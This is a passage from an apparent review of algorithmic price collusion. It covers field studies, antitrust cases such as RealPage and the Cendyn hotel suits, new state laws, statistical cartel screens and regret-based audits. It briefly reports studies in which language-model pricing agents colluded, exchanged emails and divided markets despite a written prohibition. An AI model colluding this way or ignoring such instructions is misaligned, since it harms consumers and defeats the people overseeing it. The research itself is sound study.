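Field data rarely show what rule a pricing program follows. In their simulations, Calvano and colleagues could force one seller to cut its price while everything else stayed the same. When a real petrol station cuts its price, it may have received a cheaper delivery or noticed fewer cars passing, and so may its rival. If the rival cuts its price soon after, it may be retaliating or responding to the same change. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would at least show whether local rivals use the same product.

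The competitive price is also unknown. The German study estimates how much adoption raised margins, not how far above the competitive level they were afterward. If some stations were already colluding tacitly before 2017, as German regulators had feared, the software raised margins that were already too high. If competition had pushed margins unusually low, part of the rise might have been a return to normal. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate competitive rents, but their estimate depends on their model of what tenants want.

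Prices also can't show whether people chose the strategy. An owner might tell a program to match every price cut, or keep a program because it has stopped undercutting a neighbour. The prices could look the same as those of a program that learned to punish cuts by itself. The statement that most petrol stations let their pricing software run without intervention comes from the companies that sell it, and it doesn't cover who chose the initial settings.

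There appears to be no public field evidence on language-model agents. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a review by the UK competition regulator, names two field studies of algorithmic collusion, by Assad and colleagues and by Musolff, but cites only simulations for language-model agents. The German data end in 2018 and the rental data in 2019, years before any business could have used a system like ChatGPT to set prices.

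## What competition law can reach, and what the cases show

Field data can show that prices rose after sellers adopted pricing software, but rarely how sellers kept them high. The outcome in court usually depends on how they did it, because competition law mainly prohibits agreements between sellers, not high prices.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, and US courts require proof of an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 covers the same conduct.

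US courts have described an agreement as a "meeting of minds", but they also care how the sellers came to that understanding. Two sellers that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing each other might seem to have one, since each must expect the other to cooperate, but plaintiffs who win have almost always had evidence that the sellers communicated. Harrington quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that Section 1 forbids only "agreeing or conspiring not to compete" and doesn't oblige sellers to compete.

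Programs that separately learn to charge high prices leave no such evidence. Harrington imagines two managers who each install a learning program, unaware that the other has done the same and unable to understand how either program works. Prices rise, and both managers are pleased. Harrington concludes that this is collusion in the economic sense but lawful under Section 1. EU law has a similar gap. It requires an agreement or concerted practice, and *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2026) contrasts this requirement with algorithms that collude without any human involvement.

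Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of an agreement, so US courts accept circumstantial evidence. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit set out the test in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). In addition to prices that move together, plaintiffs must point to "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a seller acting alone, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. In a market with few sellers, the first two factors may show only that the sellers watch one another.

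### RealPage

The easiest cases involve software that carries out a deal people have already made. In a 2016 case, the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to keep to the agreement.

The RealPage litigation is harder because the alleged agreement was made through a supplier. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that RealPage's software set rents using confidential data from competing landlords and had features designed to limit rent cuts. It also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information.

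RealPage agreed to settle the government's case in November 2025. Under the terms, its software:

- may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent
- may learn from such data only once the data are at least 12 months old
- may not model geographic effects for any area smaller than a state
- must lose or change the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents

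RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government in its case against landlords. The company admitted nothing, and the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars treating the settlement as evidence against the company. In May 2026 the government defended the settlement against a group that favours tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A July filing by the Justice Department (2026) refers to the judgment as entered.

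In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved the renters' settlements, which total $359,925,000. That total equals about three and a half months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019, although the settlements cover seven years. A settlement also reflects each side's chance of losing, so the gap doesn't show that their estimate was wrong. The payments don't show that the landlords colluded, either. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing and the court hasn't decided who is right, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website.

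### Two hotel cases about the same software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City brought separate suits over pricing software sold by Cendyn. Both groups alleged that hotels gave the software confidential prices and occupancy figures, and both cited Cendyn's claim that hotels accept 90 percent of its recommendations. Yet one suit failed on appeal and the other survived.

| | *Gibson v. Cendyn* | *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* |
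|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Las Vegas Strip | Atlantic City casinos |
| Court and date | Ninth Circuit, 15 August 2025 | Third Circuit, 29 July 2026 |
| Claim on appeal | Each hotel's separate software licence restrained trade | The hotels agreed among themselves to fix prices through the software |
| Did the guests allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another? | No | Yes |
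| Result | The case stays dismissed | The case goes ahead |

The Las Vegas guests first claimed a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors (the spokes) each deal with the same company (the hub) and also agree with one another. They dropped that claim on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit assumed in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* that the hotels had bought the software independently. The judges compared the software to a market research firm that advises several hotels. Each hotel may charge more because it understands its customers better, but it has as much reason as before to compete with the others.

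The judges said their analysis might have changed if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared confidential data among hotels. They also said that a hotel's freedom to reject a recommendation would not protect it if it had agreed with other hotels to follow the recommendations. They didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a supplier the final say over the firm's prices.

In Atlantic City, the guests alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data and that each hotel knew this. They also alleged that hotels needed a special override to depart from a recommendation, that Cendyn scored them on how often they departed, and that a Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the complaint didn't explain how the software exchanged the data. The Third Circuit answered that guests can't be expected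 to explain secret software before they have had a chance to obtain the company's records.

The complaint's price figures are less convincing. In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them, which implies that room revenue rose by about 19 percent, while US consumer prices rose by about 14 percent. The judges could think of "no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping rates high as occupancy fell, because they thought a casino should want to fill its rooms with guests who gamble. But renting fewer rooms at higher rates may have been more profitable. The hotels may also have kept rates high because they expected rivals to match any cut, which the judges recognised in the same opinion as lawful in a market with few sellers. Whether the hotels lost more in gambling revenue than they gained from higher room rates is a question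 for the next stage of the case, when the guests will need more evidence.

Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as breaking from the Ninth. The two courts disagree less than their opposite results suggest, because they considered different claims and allegations. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement among the software's users can survive only if the plaintiffs allege pooling of confidential data.

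### What nobody has proved

No court or competition authority appears to have found that pricing programs learned to collude by themselves. The poster sellers had made an agreement. The RealPage and hotel cases concern a shared supplier and shared data, and the plaintiffs' theory would apply equally to software that followed fixed rules written by a person.

The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Under the test, if "a guy named Bob" isn't allowed to collect every seller's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. The test works well for RealPage and Cendyn, but when two programs learn separately, no intermediary plays Bob's role.

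Cases involving language-model agents could fall on either side of this line. The GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' study had the same supplier, but each saw only public prices and its own results, so a case against their owners would look more like *Gibson*. If the supplier retrained the model on both sellers' confidential sales, as could happen in the market Cao and Hu describe, the case would look more like *Cornish-Adebiyi*. Emails like those between the agents in Vending-Bench would be the kind of communication courts normally look for, but a court would still have to decide whether firms had agreed to something no manager knew about.

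### Rules written for pricing algorithms

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight to petrol companies, sets out two prohibitions. Nobody may use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and nobody may coerce someone else into adopting the price it recommends.

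The definition doesn't distinguish confidential data from public data, so it is broader than the standard emerging in federal cases. But these provisions don't make using such an algorithm illegal in itself, and the definition excludes programs that only one seller uses. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts suggesting that the sellers did not act independently. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

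New York's law covers only housing but goes further. Since 15 December 2025, the state has treated a landlord as party to an unlawful agreement if the landlord sets rents on the advice of software that coordinates between landlords and does so "knowingly or with reckless disregard" (quoted in Rosen, *Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). The state therefore doesn't have to show that the landlords agreed with each other. Landlords may still use software that draws only on data from their own buildings, as long as nobody shares those data (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect*, 2025).

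RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that it restricts lawful advice and so violates the right to free speech. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) reported in December that the request for an injunction was still pending. A separate New York law requires companies to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This disclosure may expose personalised pricing, but it wouldn't reveal collusion.

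The UK has passed no comparable rule. In its March 2026 statement, the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, accepts that programs which predictably follow a price leader and punish price cuts break the Chapter I prohibition only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. But it says it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without establishing whether the firms had reached any understanding. It treats collusion by autonomous AI systems as possible but doesn't claim to have found any.

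The CMA also warns firms not to let a rival's confidential information influence their prices, even if they never see that information. It suggests that firms using language models test how different prompts affect pricing and consider explicitly telling the models not to collude. Testing prompts makes sense because changing a few words had a large effect on prices in the experiments of Fish and colleagues. Instructions are a weaker safeguard, since a written prohibition barely reduced market division in the experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

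### Prohibiting pricing rules instead of agreements

Harrington proposes closing the gap by making certain pricing rules illegal, however a program came to use them. Courts look for communication because they can't see the strategy in a manager's head. But an investigator can, at least in principle, inspect a program's strategy by reading its code or by feeding it invented prices and recording its responses.

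Harrington proposes that researchers decide which pricing rules to prohibit by running learning programs in simulated markets. They would look for properties that the programs' rules have when prices end up high but not when prices end up competitive. They would then bar the programs from using rules with those properties and check whether prices fall.

The main objection to such a prohibition is that it could punish ordinary competition. In its *Amicus Brief* in the Las Vegas case, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warned against exposing companies to liability for "rational and efficient economic behavior". ICLE was writing about shared software, but the worry is stronger for a rule that requires no agreement.

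The headphone market shows how hard it can be to distinguish collusion from competition. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, the second program dropped its price to about 1.54. By the demand formula, a seller maximising only that period's profit would have charged about 1.59, so most of the drop is what a competitor would do anyway. The stronger sign of collusion is that the second program had been charging 1.78 beforehand, when 1.61 would have earned it more immediately. But a court that penalised the seller for that would in effect be ordering it to undercut its rival, which Posner said the law doesn't require.

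A prohibition could avoid this by targeting only programs that both hold back from a profitable price cut while a rival's price is high and answer the rival's cuts more harshly than short-term profit would justify. That would spare a program that only matches the market, but it would also miss many of the high prices in this literature, including those that come from poor exploration or from different repricing speeds. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue for regulating when and how firms set prices, because algorithms can raise prices without collusion. Such rules could backfire if they stopped programs from reading rivals' prices, because in Wu and Zeevi's model the programs that take those prices into account are the ones that end up competing.

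### What an auditor would have to prove

| Approach | What the auditor would have to prove | Main evidence | Would it cover programs that learned separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or concerted practice (US, EU, UK) | The firms reached an understanding to limit competition | Messages, meetings, contracts and exchanges of data | No |
| California's law | At least two users, competitor data, and a conspiracy or coercion | Contracts, data sources and limits on overriding a price | No |
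| New York's law on rents | The software coordinated between landlords, and the landlord knew or recklessly ignored this | Data sources, and what the supplier told the landlord | No |
| UK market investigation | Something about the market harms competition | Prices, costs and how firms set prices | Yes, though it leads to remedies, not fines |
| Harrington's proposal | The program uses a prohibited pricing rule | The code, or the program's replies to test prices | Yes |

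Under the first approach, an auditor could find a perfect reward-punishment strategy in a seller's code and still have no proof of an offence. Under Harrington's approach, that finding could be enough, but only if the auditor can show that the seller's program used the strategy in the market. For a language-model agent, the auditor would need the exact model, prompt and notes the agent was using at the time. An auditor applying a standard based on regret would instead judge whether the seller's past prices were reasonable replies to its rivals' prices, and could do so without knowing how the program chose them.

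## Detecting collusion from market prices

A competition authority can't inspect every pricing program, so it needs a way to choose which markets to investigate. A screen is a statistical test that does this with market data, usually prices or auction bids that outsiders can collect without alerting the sellers. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) separates screening from verification, the later stage in which investigators use detailed cost and demand data to rule out competition as an explanation.

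*Cartel Screening Is for Companies, Law Firms, and Economic Consultancies* (Harrington, 2021) gives two reasons why screening can work. Colluding sellers must price differently from competing ones to gain anything by colluding, and the work of keeping a cartel together leaves traces. A cartel can disguise its prices, but doing so usually reduces its profit.

Economists designed these screens to find human cartels. Harrington admits that the theory behind them barely distinguishes explicit from tacit collusion. That is a drawback for a prosecutor who has to prove an agreement, but it means the screens might also detect programs that separately learned to collude.

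### Four kinds of screen

| What the screen flags | What it assumes | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Prices far above estimated cost, or above prices elsewhere | The cost estimate is right, or the comparison market is similar and competitive | Distinctive products, patents, shoppers who find it hard to compare prices |
| Prices that barely change | Costs or demand moved enough to make competing sellers change their prices | Steady costs, long contracts |
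| A sudden change in how prices behave | The data cover the periods before and after the change | A jump in input prices, a merger, a seller leaving the market |
| Prices that move together once shared costs are removed | The analyst has removed every cost that the sellers share | A supplier or source of information that the analyst didn't know they shared |

A high margin over cost is weak evidence of collusion by itself. Harrington points out that many industries have high margins without signs of collusion, while a cartel in a fiercely competitive industry may only raise margins to a level that is normal elsewhere. Comparing prices across markets works better. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, asphalt suppliers all bid 10.25 cents a gallon for contracts with Oklahoma's highway department, while charging an average of 6 cents in other states. Delivery cost at most 2.48 cents, so any supplier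 could have bid 10.24 cents, paid for delivery and still kept 7.76, more than the 6 cents they charged elsewhere on average. The comparison would have failed if the suppliers had also been colluding in the other states. Pricing software makes this kind of failure more likely, because one vendor may serve sellers in every market an investigator could use for comparison.

Colluding sellers may also change their prices less often, since each change requires coordination and could unsettle the cartel. In *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, Harrington and Imhof describe a frozen perch cartel in which the standard deviation of the price was 2.2 percent of the average while the cartel operated and 9.5 percent afterwards. Costs were only slightly steadier in the cartel years. Prices in the lysine cartel were also unusually stable, but prices in the citric acid cartel varied more than under competition.

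Stable prices are an even weaker sign of collusion when programs set them. In the headphone simulations of Calvano and colleagues, costs and demand never changed, so competing sellers would have kept their prices steady too. A screen for stable prices would also miss the sessions that ended in price cycles and the price-resetting software on Amazon.

A break in prices is often easiest to see when a cartel collapses, because a cartel can raise its prices gradually but can't control how it ends. When a cartel selling generic drugs to Mexico's largest public health provider collapsed, the prices of insulin and calcium suddenly fell and began to vary. Learning programs might produce a similar break when one seller replaces its software, because the programs then have to learn to coordinate again. A sharp fall in every seller's price just after one of them changed programs would be worth investigating,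 although the new program might only be competing harder.

The date of a suspected break should come from outside the price data. An analyst who picks the date by looking at a price series and then runs a standard test on the same series will find too many breaks. When the date is unknown, as the adoption dates were in the German petrol study, stricter tests exist.

The fourth screen works best on sealed bids, which firms submit without seeing each other's. Harrington describes how the economists Bajari and Ye applied it to 138 road-maintenance contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas. They estimated how a firm's bid depended on factors such as its distance from the site and its spare capacity, then checked whether the unexplained parts of two firms' bids were correlated. Of the 23 pairs of firms they could test, four showed a correlation that was significant at the 5 percent level, when chance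 alone would produce about one. Three of those pairs rarely bid against each other. In the remaining pair, one firm's bid-rigging in the 1980s had led to a prison sentence, and the other firm had paid damages for colluding with it.

Yet when Bajari and Ye compared full models of competition and collusion, they concluded that the firms were almost certainly competing. The collusive models implied some markups far higher than industry experts thought plausible. The experts may have been poor judges of extreme markups, but the case shows that a suspicious pair of firms can look competitive under closer study. A careful cartel can also pass the correlation test. If each member works out its competitive bid and then adds the same percentage as the others, the unexplained parts of their bids remain independent.

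Where sellers can see each other's prices, correlated prices are much weaker evidence of collusion, because a seller interested only in current profit will also partly follow a rival's price cut. Harrington cites a model in which independent changes in sellers' costs make competing sellers' prices move together but leave colluding sellers' prices independent. Investigators still need to compare sellers. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests that examine one seller at a time can miss coordination that appears only in how sellers' bids move together.

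### Bids that no competitor would make

Most of these screens depend on a model of competition, and a wrong model can make innocent sellers look guilty. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) develops tests that assume much less. It studies Japanese public works auctions, in which firms submit sealed bids and the lowest bidder wins the contract at the price it bid.

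A 2021 draft by Chassang and colleagues covers about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national ones. For each bid, they calculated how far it was above or below the lowest rival bid. Many losing bids were within a few percent of the winning bid, but surprisingly few were nearly equal to it. The winners could therefore have bid slightly more and still won.

Suppose a firm bids $1 million in each of 100 auctions and wins 20. If it could have bid 1 percent more every time and still won all 20, it has thrown away $200,000. A competing firm should bid that low only if the higher bids would have cost it enough contracts. If D(ρ) is the fraction of auctions a firm would win after raising all its bids by a fraction ρ, competition requires

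D(0) ≥ (1 + ρ) × D(ρ)

In the example, the 1 percent increase must reduce expected wins from 20 to 19.8 or fewer. The analyst doesn't need to know the firm's costs, because winning fewer contracts can't increase the cost of doing the work. Bidders may also know things the analyst doesn't, as long as their expectations about winning are right on average.

Small price cuts also looked profitable. According to the draft, a 2 percent cut would have let a bidder win more than four times as often, which would have raised expected profit for any firm whose costs were less than about 97 percent of its bid. This second test therefore does need a limit on costs, which the analyst can set as a minimum markup.

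Japan's competition authority had investigated four groups of firms in the national data. Before the investigations, all four groups' bids had a gap around the winning bid. Afterwards, the gap disappeared for three of them. The fourth, a group of concrete suppliers, at first denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding. A likely reason for the gap is that a cartel chooses the winner in advance and tells the other members to bid clearly higher.

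*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes another sign that bidders agreed on the winner in advance. In some Japanese auctions, everyone bids again if all the first bids exceed a secret maximum. The lowest bidder in the first round was lowest again more than 95 percent of the time, even when the two lowest bids had almost tied. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time, as one would expect from firms with similar bids.

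Failing these tests doesn't prove collusion. Chassang and colleagues assume that winning a contract today doesn't affect a firm's future costs. A firm might bid unusually low to gain experience that would make later jobs cheaper, though they think this is unlikely to explain their data.

The tests are also harder to apply to pricing programs. Headphone sellers that collude tacitly give up profit by not cutting their prices, so a test for profitable price increases would miss them. To test for profitable cuts, an outsider would have to estimate how many shoppers each cut would attract, which is much easier with a seller's own records. In advertising auctions, the analyst has to assume a limit on what an advertisement might be worth to a bidder, because no limit is as natural as the minimum of zero for a contractor's costs.

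### Two tests for pricing algorithms

Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, allow for competing sellers that make mistakes. The regulator sees two sellers' prices and some of the changes in demand, but doesn't know exactly how demand depends on price. The test has four steps:

1. Assume that competing sellers miss the competitive prices by random errors that follow a known type of distribution. In the simulations this is an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones rare.
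2. Find the demand formula that makes the observed prices look as competitive as possible.
3. Calculate the errors that remain in each period.
4. Find the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of those errors and the best-fitting exponential one, and reject competition if the gap reaches a threshold.

Hespanhol and Aswani simulated sellers that competed with small errors and sellers that maximised their combined profit. They ran each case once for each number of observations. These are five of the eight sample sizes:

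| Observations | Threshold | Gap when competing | Gap when colluding | Collusion detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.317 | 0.261 | No |
| 20 | 0.234 | 0.206 | 0.263 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.150 | 0.089 | 0.301 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.322 | Yes |
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.335 | Yes |

The test never flagged the competing sellers in eight runs, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy. Its threshold allows a 5 percent false alarm rate, and at that rate eight runs would produce no false alarms about two thirds of the time.

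With ten observations, the test missed the collusion, even though the errors averaged about 8.3 for the colluding sellers and 0.03 for the competing ones. The test checks only whether the errors have the right shape, because the regulator doesn't know how accurate competing sellers normally are. A regulator that knew this could have caught the colluding sellers at once.

The simulated cartel also maximised joint profit from the start, and Hespanhol and Aswani leave for later research the collusion that programs learn. Their test could reject competition because the demand formula was wrong or because honest sellers' errors followed a different distribution from the one it assumes.

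Carissimo and colleagues propose a test for Q-learning programs in particular. It starts from the only pairing of settings in their simulations that neither designer had a reason to change. In that pairing, both programs picked a random price 28 percent of the time, so at least one was choosing at random in nearly half of all rounds. The test checks whether a market's prices look like the result:

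1. If prices show little random variation, reject the idea that the designers chose their settings competitively.
2. If prices vary but the two sellers' patterns differ, reject it too, because the competitive settings are the same for both.
3. If the patterns match but the average price isn't near the bottom of the possible range, reject it again.

An auditor can make this more exact by simulating programs with the competitive settings and comparing the distribution of their prices with that of the market prices. Carissimo and colleagues call the procedure schematic. They argue that the price patterns in their simulations differ enough for statistical tests to tell them apart.

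The main difficulty is that sellers can fail the test without colluding. Two shops that steadily charged the competitive price would fail at the first step, and the procedure lists competitive pricing as one possible explanation for steady prices. Two honest sellers with different costs could fail at the second. The test also assumes that both sellers use Q-learning, and Carissimo and colleagues say their greatest limitation is that nobody knows which algorithms companies use. For now, the test is better suited to checking simulated markets than to choosing which real markets to investigate.

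### From a flagged market to an inquiry

Even an accurate screen will mostly flag innocent markets if collusion is rare. Take a hypothetical economy with 1,000 markets, of which 20 are collusive. A screen catches 90 percent of the collusive markets but also flags 5 percent of the others:

| | Markets | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 20 | 18 |
| Competitive | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

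Only 27 percent of the flagged markets are collusive. Applying a second screen with the same accuracy to them would leave about 16 collusive markets and two or three competitive ones still flagged, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first screen's. But a jump in the cost of a shared input could cause several screens to flag the same competitive market.

Repeated evidence about the same firms can also help detect collusion. Harrington and Imhof report that machine-learning screens correctly classified 84 percent of 584 Swiss tenders as collusive or competitive. A 16 percent error rate is far too high to justify accusing the bidders in a single tender. Harrington and Imhof instead suggest looking closely at a region, type of contract or group of firms if the screen flags more than half of its tenders. The Swiss screens were trained on cartels that investigators had already exposed. Authorities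 have no such collection of confirmed cases for programs that learned to collude by themselves, so a similar screen would have to be trained on simulations.

A buyer that suspects collusion can change its auction rules without having to prove it. Chassang and Kawai suggest hiding the losing bids, which makes it harder for cartel members to check on each other. But they caution that suspicious bids alone often give no grounds for legal action.

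A screen can justify opening an inquiry. In South Africa, a screen of the cement industry gave the authorities enough evidence for a dawn raid. The raid led companies to confess in exchange for leniency, and convictions followed. If programs had learned by themselves to keep prices high, a raid might find no messages and nobody with anything to confess. Investigators would need the sellers' pricing records and the programs themselves.

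## Auditing a seller's own records

A seller can find out how many shoppers a price cut attracts by trying one, and learning programs do this all the time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that sellers keep records of these experiments so that an auditor can check whether each seller's prices made sense for a firm that was competing. The auditor doesn't need rivals' records or the program's code, which is hard to inspect and reveals little if the program is a neural network.

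### Plain and calibrated regret

Suppose a seller charged price pₜ in period t, for T periods. Let xₜ(p) be what it would have sold in that period at some other price p, with its rivals' prices as they were. Its profit would have been

uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p)

Plain regret is the average gain from charging the best single price throughout:

plain regret = max over p of (1/T) Σₜ [ uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

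Calibrated (swap) regret allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. If σ is a rule such as "charge 1.66 whenever you charged 1.93, and 1.47 whenever you charged 1.55", then

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Calibrated regret is never lower than plain regret, because σ may also replace every price with the same one.

Hartline and colleagues show why an auditor needs the stricter measure. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each shopper values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise shoppers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Using this private information, it earns about 0.178 per shopper, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with the best single price.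 It therefore has no plain regret, and an auditor using that measure would miss the collusion. The stricter measure detects it, because seller 1 would have earned 0.191 by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

A year later, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang refined the audit and proved that plain regret can miss high prices even when nobody has private information. Many standard learning programs, including Exp3, favour the prices with the highest total profit so far. A price that did well early keeps a high total for some time after it stops doing well, and a rival can exploit the delay. In the market they construct, the rival steers such a program to high prices for a substantial share of the periods. Both sellers earn more than they could by competing, and neither ends up with plain regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning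 Algorithms*, explains that a program with no calibrated regret resists this manipulation because it judges each price only by the periods in which it charged that price.

Plain regret still has some use as a standard. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a result by Nadav and Piliouras that when no seller has plain regret, the price approaches the competitive level as the number of sellers grows. But this result helps least when there are few sellers, which is when collusion is most likely.

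### Why low regret counts as competing

Hartline and colleagues assume that a seller isn't colluding if its prices are roughly the best response to the market it faces. A colluding seller repeatedly passes up profitable price cuts, and the profit it gives up is its regret. A program that is still learning also makes mistakes, so they require only that its average calibrated regret shrink towards zero over time.

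Any seller can meet this standard, whatever its rivals do, by using existing learning algorithms that guarantee it. The standard also allows prices to move together. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays, and each may be giving its best reply to the same rise in demand. If every seller meets the standard, the market approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which each price is the seller's best reply given the information used to choose it. In the headphone market, the only such equilibrium is for every seller to charge the competitive price.

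The demand formula gives the regret of a headphone seller when both sellers hold the same price:

| Price both charge | Profit | Best price against that rival | Profit at that price | Regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.2229 | 1.47 | 0.2229 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 0.2725 | 1.53 | 0.2777 | 0.005 |
| 1.70 | 0.3042 | 1.57 | 0.3214 | 0.017 |
| 1.78 | 0.3230 | 1.61 | 0.3553 | 0.032 |
| 1.93 | 0.3375 | 1.66 | 0.4117 | 0.074 |

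Here plain and calibrated regret are equal, because each seller uses only one price. Regret rises slowly at first as the price increases. At a price of 1.70, the sellers make 71 percent of the extra profit available from collusion, but their regret is less than a quarter of its level at the joint-monopoly price. An auditor who allows small amounts of regret will therefore let substantial overcharging pass.

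### From records to a verdict

The audit has five steps:

1. In every period, the seller records the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability with which its program would have chosen each price on its list.
2. The auditor uses these records to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices.
3. The auditor calculates calibrated regret for every cost the seller could plausibly have.
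4. The auditor keeps the lowest of those figures, giving the seller the benefit of the doubt.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error. With a target regret of r, the seller passes if the total is no more than 2r.

The second step works because the program chooses at random. Suppose a headphone seller facing a rival at 1.93 tries 1.66 in 2 percent of periods, and 62 percent of shoppers then buy from it. To estimate sales at 1.66, the auditor records 0.62 divided by 0.02, or 31, for each of those periods and zero for every other period. The average over all periods is 0.62, the correct share of shoppers. Simply comparing sales at different prices could mislead, because a seller may cut its price when demand is weak. Dividing by the recorded probability corrects for this.

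The original audit requires the seller to try every price on its list now and then. A program that doesn't do this can be changed to pick a random price occasionally and otherwise set prices as before. A competitive headphone seller that chose at random among 15 prices in 15 percent of periods would lose about 3 percent of its profit.

Enough data makes the verdict reliable. A seller with regret of at most r will then probably pass, and one with regret of at least 2r at every plausible cost will probably fail. If f is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, k the number of prices, P the highest price and w the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price, the number of periods that suffices is

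T = 2 ln(2k²/f) × (kP/r)² × (1/w + 1)²

Halving r quadruples the data needed. Doubling the number of prices increases the data needed about sixteenfold if the seller experiments for the same share of the time, because the seller then tries each price half as often. Greater certainty requires little extra data by comparison, because f appears only inside the logarithm.

For the headphone market, with a 5 percent chance of error and 15 percent of periods spent experimenting, the formula gives:

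| Prices on the list | Target regret r | Lowest shared price that should fail | Periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.037 | 1.93 | 1.2 billion |
| 15 | 0.037 | 1.93 | 118 billion |
| 15 | 0.016 | 1.78 | 634 billion |

If a seller set one price every five minutes, even the smallest of these audits would take about 11,000 years. The formula gives an amount of data that is always enough, and a real audit might need far less. But *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that the requirement is large and recommends the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales. Finding a test that needs less data remains an open problem.

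### Sellers that avoid some prices

Honest sellers may have reasons not to try every price. A shop may charge $2.99 but never $3.00, or avoid the number 13. The refined audit allows this by measuring pessimistic regret, the highest calibrated regret consistent with the records. It assumes that raising a price never increases sales. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes sales would have equaled those at the next lower price the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every shopper would have bought.

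A headphone seller that competes at 1.47 and sometimes tries 1.75 would find that 23 percent of shoppers buy at 1.75. Even if 23 percent also bought at 1.97, the seller would earn 0.221 there, less than the 0.223 it earns at 1.47, so it can rule out 1.97 without ever charging it. But a seller that has only ever charged 1.47 would fail the audit, because the seller has to show that its price is a good one and the auditor would have to assume that every shopper would have bought at 1.46.

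If the program changes its behaviour slowly, the refined audit can also estimate the probabilities from the prices themselves by counting how often each price appears within a short window. Nobody yet has a test for whether a program changes slowly enough.

Both versions assess only what a program did, so a seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes if the competitive one comes up. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no test using only such records could assess what the program might have done.

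### When the auditor doesn't know the cost

The fourth step gives a seller the benefit of the doubt about its cost, which can let a colluding seller pass. The headphone seller that holds its price at 1.93 has regret of 0.074 at its true cost of 1. If the auditor accepts that its cost might be 1.20, its regret falls to 0.031. At a cost of 1.40 its regret is 0.005, and at 1.53 it is zero, because a competitive seller with that cost would charge 1.93.

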